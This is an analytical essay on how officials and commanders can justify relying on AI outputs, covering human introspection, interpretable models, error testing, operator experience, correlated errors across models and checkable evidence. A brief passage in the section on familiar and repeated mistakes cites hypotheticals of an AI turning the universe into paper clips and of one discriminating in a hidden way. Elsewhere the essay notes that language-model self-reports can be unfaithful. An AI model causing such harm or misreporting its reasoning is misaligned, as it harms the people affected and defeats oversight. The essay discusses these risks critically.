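Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 64 people, who chose between pictures while a camera measured their pupils. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and on average they widened after both reported and unreported switches. At the end, participants reviewed all the pairs and marked those they thought the researchers had switched. Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the switches they did not report. Many had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the switches were part of the experiment.

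That average combines two different results. With colour photographs, people later identified 83% of the switches they had not reported, but with faces, which are closer to the original experiment, they identified only 29%. The 29% figure is probably too low, because people also failed to recognise about half of the face switches they had reported at the time. Both experiments used a computer, and people may react differently to a card trick. Choice blindness is therefore probably less common than the early results suggested, but it still occurs.

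This criticism is only partly reassuring for anyone who relies on official reasons. Ten people in the photograph experiment never reported a switch, and eight of them said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. They knew what they had chosen but gave a false account of it because that seemed to be what the situation required. An official who has to defend a superior's decision is under much stronger pressure to do the same.

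The best evidence for self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine features, then rated how much each feature had counted. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. For homes, the two sets of weights had an average correlation of 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 is a perfect match. For films it was 0.57. Other people who saw the same choices and earned a bonus for accuracy did worse, so the participants were not just working out their reasons from their own behaviour. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

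These results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's, because the participants knew in advance that they should pay attention to how they chose, and the researchers gave them a list of everything that could matter. A caseworker with a checklist is in a similar position and may report quite accurately how much each item counted, but the checklist won't include influences such as a claimant's accent. Participants' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits that Morris and colleagues measured predicted who would do well.

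People's accounts of their own decisions have some of the same weaknesses as language models' self-reports, but under good conditions people explain themselves better than the double-standard argument suggests.

### Accuracy before explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine, proven accuracy should come before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still not certain how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. London wants hospitals to test AI systems against the alternatives and use them only for tasks at which they have proved accurate. He calls a blanket preference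 for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against this charge.

The two sides differ, for example, over a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in the data, but only because hospitals sent such patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care might have turned them away. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct. London replies that the original model accurately predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs intensive care. He is right, but somebody has to notice that mistake, and a readable model makes it easier to notice.

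His argument also requires a way to measure accuracy, and armies get much less feedback on their decisions than hospitals do.

### Questioning, commitment and punishment

One reply to the double-standard argument is that a tribunal can question a person. A caseworker asked why they refused a claim may give a plausible story, but many of the most useful questions are about events, such as whether they opened the file and whom they phoned. People can lie or misremember events too, but records and other witnesses can contradict them. In the NEH case, testimony helped to show that the official with legal power over the grants did not know where the reasons for cancelling them came from.

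An investigator can use logs to answer some of these questions about a model. The investigator can also run the model again with one fact changed, such as a claimant's nationality, but can't make a caseworker forget that fact and decide again.

Giving a reason also commits the person who gives it. If a caseworker refuses a claim because there is no lease and the claimant then produces one, the caseworker must approve the claim or find another reason, and a tribunal will ask why they did not give that reason before. The next claimant with a lease can point to the same decision. The caseworker is committed even if the missing lease was not what led to the refusal. A vague reason such as "having regard to all the circumstances" creates no such commitment. A language model can give a reason in one case and ignore it in the next, unless the agency adopts that reason as its own rule.

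Explaining a choice may commit people to it partly by changing their own preferences. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether endorsing a choice one never made affects later choices. In the Singapore experiment, people who explained a choice came to prefer the face they believed they had chosen, but only for minutes, not days or weeks. An official who defends an invented reason may therefore briefly come to believe it. That could make a mistake harder to admit at the time, but the effect is too short-lived to keep decisions consistent, so agencies still need written records of their reasons.

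A person who makes a bad decision can lose a job or go to prison, but software can't be punished. Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist because people's motives lead them to decide badly. Software has no such motives, they argue, so penalties only bring people up to the standard it already meets.

This overlooks the people around the software. A supplier may skip a test, and an official trying to meet a quota may approve outputs without reading them. Before the Minab strike, officers reportedly bypassed warnings to save time. They might have slowed down if they had expected to answer for it, whereas no penalty could have made Maven more careful. Investigators don't need an accurate account of an officer's thinking to establish that the officer dismissed a warning. But people who fear penalties may put more effort into writing defensible reasons than into deciding well.

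### Familiar mistakes and repeated ones

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that AI may be as transparent as people but argues that its hidden processes are more dangerous. Human processes evolved slowly and are much the same from person to person, whereas AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals, so they can fail in ways that no human would. Hill's examples range from a machine that turns the universe into paper clips to a system that discriminates in a new and well-hidden way. A military planner can anticipate that a tired sentry might mistake a shovel for a rifle, but is unlikely to guess that a model relies on a time stamp in the corner of an image.

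Hill offers no measurements, and people are not especially good at predicting human mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Latané and Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. The participants denied that the others had influenced them, and people who only heard about the experiments did not expect such an influence either. But once researchers have found such a weakness in people, an army can spend decades training soldiers to resist it, whereas a model's weaknesses may change with the next update. This difference seems to be the strongest part of Hill's argument, though it matters less for a model that nobody retrains.

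The other worry is that one model can repeat the same error in thousands of cases. Zerilli and colleagues answer that powerful people affect millions too, and that a supreme court's ruling binds everyone in a similar position. Their answer responds well to the worry about scale, but it does not address how errors get caught.

Suppose an agency wrongly decides 1,000 out of 10,000 claims. If caseworkers made those decisions and their mistakes were independent, a second caseworker with the same error rate would repeat only about 100 of the mistakes. If a model made them, running it again would repeat nearly all 1,000. Real caseworkers would repeat a number in between because they share training and prejudices, just as the shoppers shared a preference for the stockings on the right.

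Simple formulas can repeat errors too, as learned models do. Idaho's benefits formula was ordinary arithmetic, and it applied the same flaws to everyone. A repeated error is easier to fix once someone finds it, because one correction can settle every case, while 1,000 unrelated mistakes may take 1,000 appeals. But each claimant sees only their own refusal, so the agency has to look for the pattern.

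### When the stated reason is not the real one

Suppose a caseworker refuses a claim because she dislikes the claimant's manner, but sincerely believes she refused it because he had not proved where he lived. Her explanation is unfaithful, but others can still check her decision and hold her to account, even if she never learns her real reason. The claimant can answer her explanation by producing a lease. A tribunal can check whether she asked him for one and whether she approved similar claims without one. Her manager can discipline her if she never read his documents, and a colleague who did not meet him can review the file.

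A true account of her thinking matters if the claimant suspects that she refused him because of his accent, or if the agency wants to stop it happening again. A war crimes court may also need to establish what a commander knew and intended. Even an honest answer is weak evidence, so investigators look at the person's messages, what they had read and how they treated similar cases. This kind of bias can be easier to investigate in a model, because an expert can rerun the model without the suspected factor.

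Zerilli and colleagues are therefore right that an agency should not demand a full account of a model's inner workings merely because people can give reasons, since human reasons don't provide such an account either. But some of the explanations they recommend resemble human reasons without committing anyone to anything. In one car insurance example, three minus signs appear next to the driver's age and two plus signs next to the number of trips at night. Like a chart of Shapley values, this doesn't show the driver what would happen if she drove less at night. In another example, the insurer tells her that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night, and she can hold the insurer to that.

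Putting a person in charge does not guarantee these advantages. An officer who approves one of Lavender's targets after 20 seconds cannot answer questions about intelligence he never read. If his only reason is that the system marked the man, a tribunal has no facts about the target to check, and his approval commits him only to trusting the system again in the next case.

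## What else can justify acting on an AI output?

An agency that cannot get a faithful explanation of an output may still have good reasons to rely on it. The agency can use a model simple enough to need no separate explanation, or rely on test results, on staff who know how the system usually behaves, or on agreement between several systems. It can also require evidence that a person can check without trusting any model.

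### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), Cynthia Rudin of Duke University argues for using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of opaque models with explanations attached. She points out that if explanations match an opaque model 90% of the time, a tenth of them are wrong, and the reader can't tell which.

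Her best-known example is a rival to COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case. A program called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, for a short list of rules. The list it found predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

CORELS produces a list of rules that predicts arrest for people who match a rule and no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet the list and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases. CORELS looks for the list that minimizes the share of past cases it gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

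Short lists are also less likely to contain typing mistakes. Rudin notes that if staff get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all 130-item forms will contain a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the figure is about 73%, compared with 3% for a form that asks only for age, sex and prior offences.

Anyone who reads the three rules can see that they flag every 19-year-old man, including those with no criminal record. Being able to read the rules doesn't settle whether a court is justified in holding age and sex against a defendant, but it lets the defendant see that there is something to dispute.

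Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always requires opacity. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the models helped the team find problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved the predictions significantly.

Later tests suggest that the loss in accuracy from using an interpretable model is often small but not always zero. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model scored 0.917 and an interpretable one 0.900 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen fraudulent claim as riskier than a randomly chosen honest one. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that models that add up a separate contribution from each factor compete well with neural networks on tables of data, but lose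 accuracy where many factors interact.

Some models that represent pairs of factors acting together still count as interpretable, because a chart can show the effect of each pair. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that these charts are often too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike's version, which allows only simple shapes, was about as accurate as standard additive models on six datasets. An agency should ask its own staff to work out a few outputs by hand before it accepts the label "interpretable".

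Readable models also take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models short took significantly longer to train. Rudin thinks the extra work is worthwhile when a flawed model could do serious harm. She suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. She also makes a weaker proposal, which would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Public buyers could put this requirement in their contracts without waiting for a new law.

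### Images and language

Short rules are much harder to write for satellite images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists image networks that became substantially more interpretable without losing accuracy, and rejects the idea that one must choose between an accurate opaque model and a weaker readable one. But these networks are still only partly interpretable, because nobody can follow their whole calculation as they can follow three rules about age and prior offences.

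For language, Leonelli writes, "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Researchers have tried to make language models more readable instead. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which training forces most weights to zero. The part of the network used for simple tasks was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that this training needs substantially more computing, and that it is still hard to keep such models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas large language models have billions.

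The company Guide Labs is more optimistic. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its model Steerling-8B, which has a layer of human-understandable concepts just before the output. Users can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a word. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. This is a good result, but an ordinary network still determines which concepts apply, and some of the output bypasses the named concepts. An analyst might learn that the concept "military vehicle" contributed to a sentence without learning why the model detected one.

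Leonelli would instead divide the work between two systems. In his example, a language model reads a benefit claim and proposes values for employment status, income, residence and contributions. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of factors joined by stated probabilities, then calculates eligibility. Experts or legal authorities write the network in advance, so a claimant can challenge a particular link in it. If the values contradict one another, the language model has to reread the file. Leonelli admits that translating text into these values is an unsolved problem, and a misreading that fits the other values could go undetected. But a claimant can check a stated monthly income of 2,300 euros against a payslip, which is much easier than disputing a chatbot's summary.

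An output can be unfair even when its basis is visible. Amsterdam tested an algorithm called Smart Check, which helped caseworkers decide which welfare applications to investigate. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, it showed which data had led to each flag. The city found bias in early tests, revised the algorithm, and tried it on live applications in 2023. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped it, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. A caseworker reading one flag at a time would have had little chance of noticing a pattern across applicants.

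### Test results and where they stop applying

When a system does the same job thousands of times, a count of its errors can justify acting on its output better than an explanation can. The count has to cover many cases. A model that makes no mistakes in 300 test cases could still have a true error rate of nearly 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

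The test cases also have to resemble the real ones. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learns to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston. The model might not work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. The paper also notes that models for predicting shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

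In war, the enemy changes conditions on purpose, for example by parking launchers under bridges once it learns that software can find them in the open. In civilian use, a new benefits law can make last year's fraud cases a poor guide to this year's. An error rate therefore needs a date and a description of where it applies. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system, that operators of lethal systems pass examinations, and that units renew their certification regularly. Software can help by counting how often its inputs fall outside the range of its training data.

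Test results are least useful for plans and forecasts. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) points out that if software labels something a tank, a person can check the sensor data to see whether it is one. A plan can't be checked this way. Even its outcome may not show whether it was sound, since the best available plan may fail and a plan based on a coincidence in the data may succeed. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found few tactical or operational combat models had ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics.

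Some uncertainty will remain however good the model is. Someone who has tossed a fair coin a million times knows the odds almost exactly but still can't predict the next toss. If software gives a 70% chance that the enemy will attack on Tuesday, testing that figure would take hundreds of similar situations, which no army has.

### Working with one system for a long time

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) argues that soldiers need to predict how a system will behave more than they need to explain it. Missiles that home in on radar signals have been in use for decades, and a soldier can use one responsibly by knowing when it will fail, without knowing how it works. In Wood's view, explanations mainly help engineers who are training a system or finding out why it misbehaved. If a weapon operates unsupervised, nobody is there to read an explanation. If it is supervised, a short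 explanation may leave out the factor that is about to cause a mistake, and a long one takes too much time to read.

Wood compares the ideal operator to the handler of a combat dog. Nobody can see inside the dog's mind, but the handler has trained with it and knows when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs better in general and still be worse at predicting this one. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including a faster, more frantic kind when Buddy knows there is food nearby. This description is little use to a stranger who doesn't know how fast Buddy normally sniffs. Wood worries that explanation features will become a formality, and that armies will move operators between systems without enough practice on each.

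He is surely right that practice matters, but software differs from dogs in ways that weaken the comparison. An update can change a model overnight while its screen looks the same. Targeting officers also get so little feedback that long experience could make them more confident without making them more skilled.

Armies could test whether experience with a system helps operators recognize its errors. They could give experienced operators a set of old cases, ask them to predict where the system went wrong, and compare their answers with those of people who had only read the manual. They would need to repeat the test after each major update.

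Wood's main historical example, the Vincennes, is also less clear than he suggests. He quotes an account that partly blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the crew rejected the system's correct output.

Pfaff's alternative is to measure how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits its surroundings. In his example, sensors detect armoured vehicles that are too spread out for defence and too irregular for an attack. Staff suspect either a feint or an attempt to protect something valuable, such as air defences, so they search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support one idea or the other. Pfaff would assess three things:

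- **Representation:** whether the system notices the odd formation and shows how uncertain it is.
- **Inference:** whether each hypothesis accounts for the evidence and agrees with what staff already know.
- **Adaptation:** whether the system and its users revise their views as results come in.

Some aspects of an AI system's performance are easy to measure. For detecting unusual events, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of alerts that are real, with recall, the share of real events that trigger an alert. Suppose there are 50 real events and the system raises 80 alerts, 40 of them real. Precision is 50%, recall is 80% and F1 is about 0.62. The score gives precision and recall equal importance, but a commander may mind a missed ambush far more than a false alarm.

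Many of Pfaff's other measures depend on scores that staff assign themselves, and he accepts that nobody can fully assess a decision until after it has been carried out. He also adopts "cognitive resonance", meaning how closely recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. This seems a risky reason to trust a system, because software that confirmed what commanders already believed would score very well. Pfaff's measures are more useful for improving a system over many exercises than for deciding whether to follow a particular recommendation.

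### Agreement between systems

Hill and Blair expect AI to produce brilliant plans that commanders can't understand, so they propose basing trust on agreement between systems. Their model is field artillery, where a mission goes ahead only if independently calculated firing solutions match within a set tolerance. Several separately developed AI systems would analyse the same problem, and a recommendation would reach the commander only if their results agreed. If they disagreed, a human would investigate what had gone wrong.

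If three systems each err 10% of the time, independently, all three are wrong in only 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if they share a stale database that misleads all of them in 5% of cases, they are all wrong at least 5% of the time, and adding ten more systems that use the same database won't change that. The table assumes a yes-or-no question and keeps each system's overall error rate at 10%.

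| | Independent errors | Shared stale database |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| All three agree | 73.0% | 85.8% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong | 1 in 730 | 1 in 17 |

Because the systems share a database, they agree more often, which would make them look more dependable to a commander even though their agreement is much weaker evidence. At Minab, several systems using the same outdated entry would probably all have classified the school as a military site.

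Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for how often two systems accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each system accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With rates of 10% and 5%, both systems accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 5% of the time if their errors overlap completely. The joint error rate can therefore differ by a factor of ten even when the accuracy of each system is known.

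Buying models from different suppliers may not do much to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models on true and false statements, using readings of their internal activity. With one type of reading, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

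Votes among many models have the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. While 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, when models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. The correlation between pairs of models had predicted only about half that rate. Any method that picks one of the models' answers, including a vote, will fail on those 17.

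These were language models answering exam-like questions. A radar and a camera watching the same vehicle would share fewer causes of error. But two artillery crews who start from the same wrong grid reference can calculate matching firing solutions and hit the wrong village. An army that wants independent checks should therefore pay more attention to where each system gets its data than to who built it.

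Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The method is to ask both systems about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both systems accept both statements, they share at least one mistake. But this check misses consistent errors, which a stale database would tend to produce.

Agreement is an especially awkward test for the plans that interest Hill and Blair most. Firing solutions are numbers, so two of them can be compared within a set tolerance, but there is no obvious way to tell whether two campaign plans match. And if only one of three systems finds a brilliant, unusual plan, the comparison will flag it as an anomaly. Staff would then have to judge the plan on its merits, which the agreement test was supposed to make unnecessary. Disagreement seems more useful than agreement,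 because it gives people a specific reason to look again.

### Evidence that a person can check

A decision-maker can also use the software to find evidence and then judge the evidence directly. This suggests that decision-support systems should link every factual claim in a recommendation to a record that the user can open, with its provenance attached.

A reviewer can test whether a system follows the rule by removing the recommendation and the score, then checking whether the remaining records would justify the decision. If only a photograph of a lorry remains, the commander was relying on the model. The links should also lead back to original sources, so that three reports based on one informant aren't counted as three pieces of evidence.

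The main danger is that the software will present evidence selectively. It could show ten accurate records that favour a strike and omit an eleventh that shows children arriving at the site every morning. Someone who doesn't know what the software recommended should therefore search for evidence against the strike, perhaps with a second system that has access to different records.

Some models are useful because they combine thousands of signals that are each too weak to cite as a reason. Their outputs can still serve as leads. A high fraud score without citable evidence could justify opening a file, but not stopping the payments. Even an investigation can be a nuisance for the applicant, according to Amsterdam's register entry.

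Rights of appeal catch some of the errors that get past these checks. An appeal works best if a new official decides the case from the records, without seeing the score first. But appeals help only people who know about the decision and have the time and confidence to challenge it. If an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 160 of the 200 who appeal win, 840 mistakes remain. The agency would have to review a random sample of unchallenged refusals to learn that such mistakes exist.

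### Matching the method to the decision

How much support an output needs depends on whether anyone can undo the decision and on how much time there is to check it.

| Decision | Example | What can justify relying on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and reversible | Sending a drone to look at a vehicle | A measured error rate in similar conditions; agreement between systems with different data |
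| Slow and reversible | Refusing a benefit | An interpretable model if it is accurate enough; evidence the claimant can see; an appeal |
| Fast and irreversible | Firing at a missile seconds away from a ship | Extensive tests in narrow, stated conditions; a crew with long practice on that system |
| Slow and irreversible | Striking a building chosen days in advance | Recent evidence that someone has checked, from sources the system did not use |

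Agencies and commanders can partly choose which of these categories a decision falls into. A decision to stop a benefit can be reversed on appeal, but a family that loses its home while waiting may never recover what it lost. The agency can make the decision more reversible by continuing payments until the appeal is over. Commanders can often slow a decision too, by sending a drone to observe the target before firing a missile.

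The missile defence crew can't wait for evidence, because the ship could be sunk in the meantime. It has to rely on work done months earlier by testers who recorded when the system mistakes an airliner for an attack, and by instructors who made the crew practise those cases. If the tests never included a busy civilian air route, the captain needs to know that before the ship sails under one.
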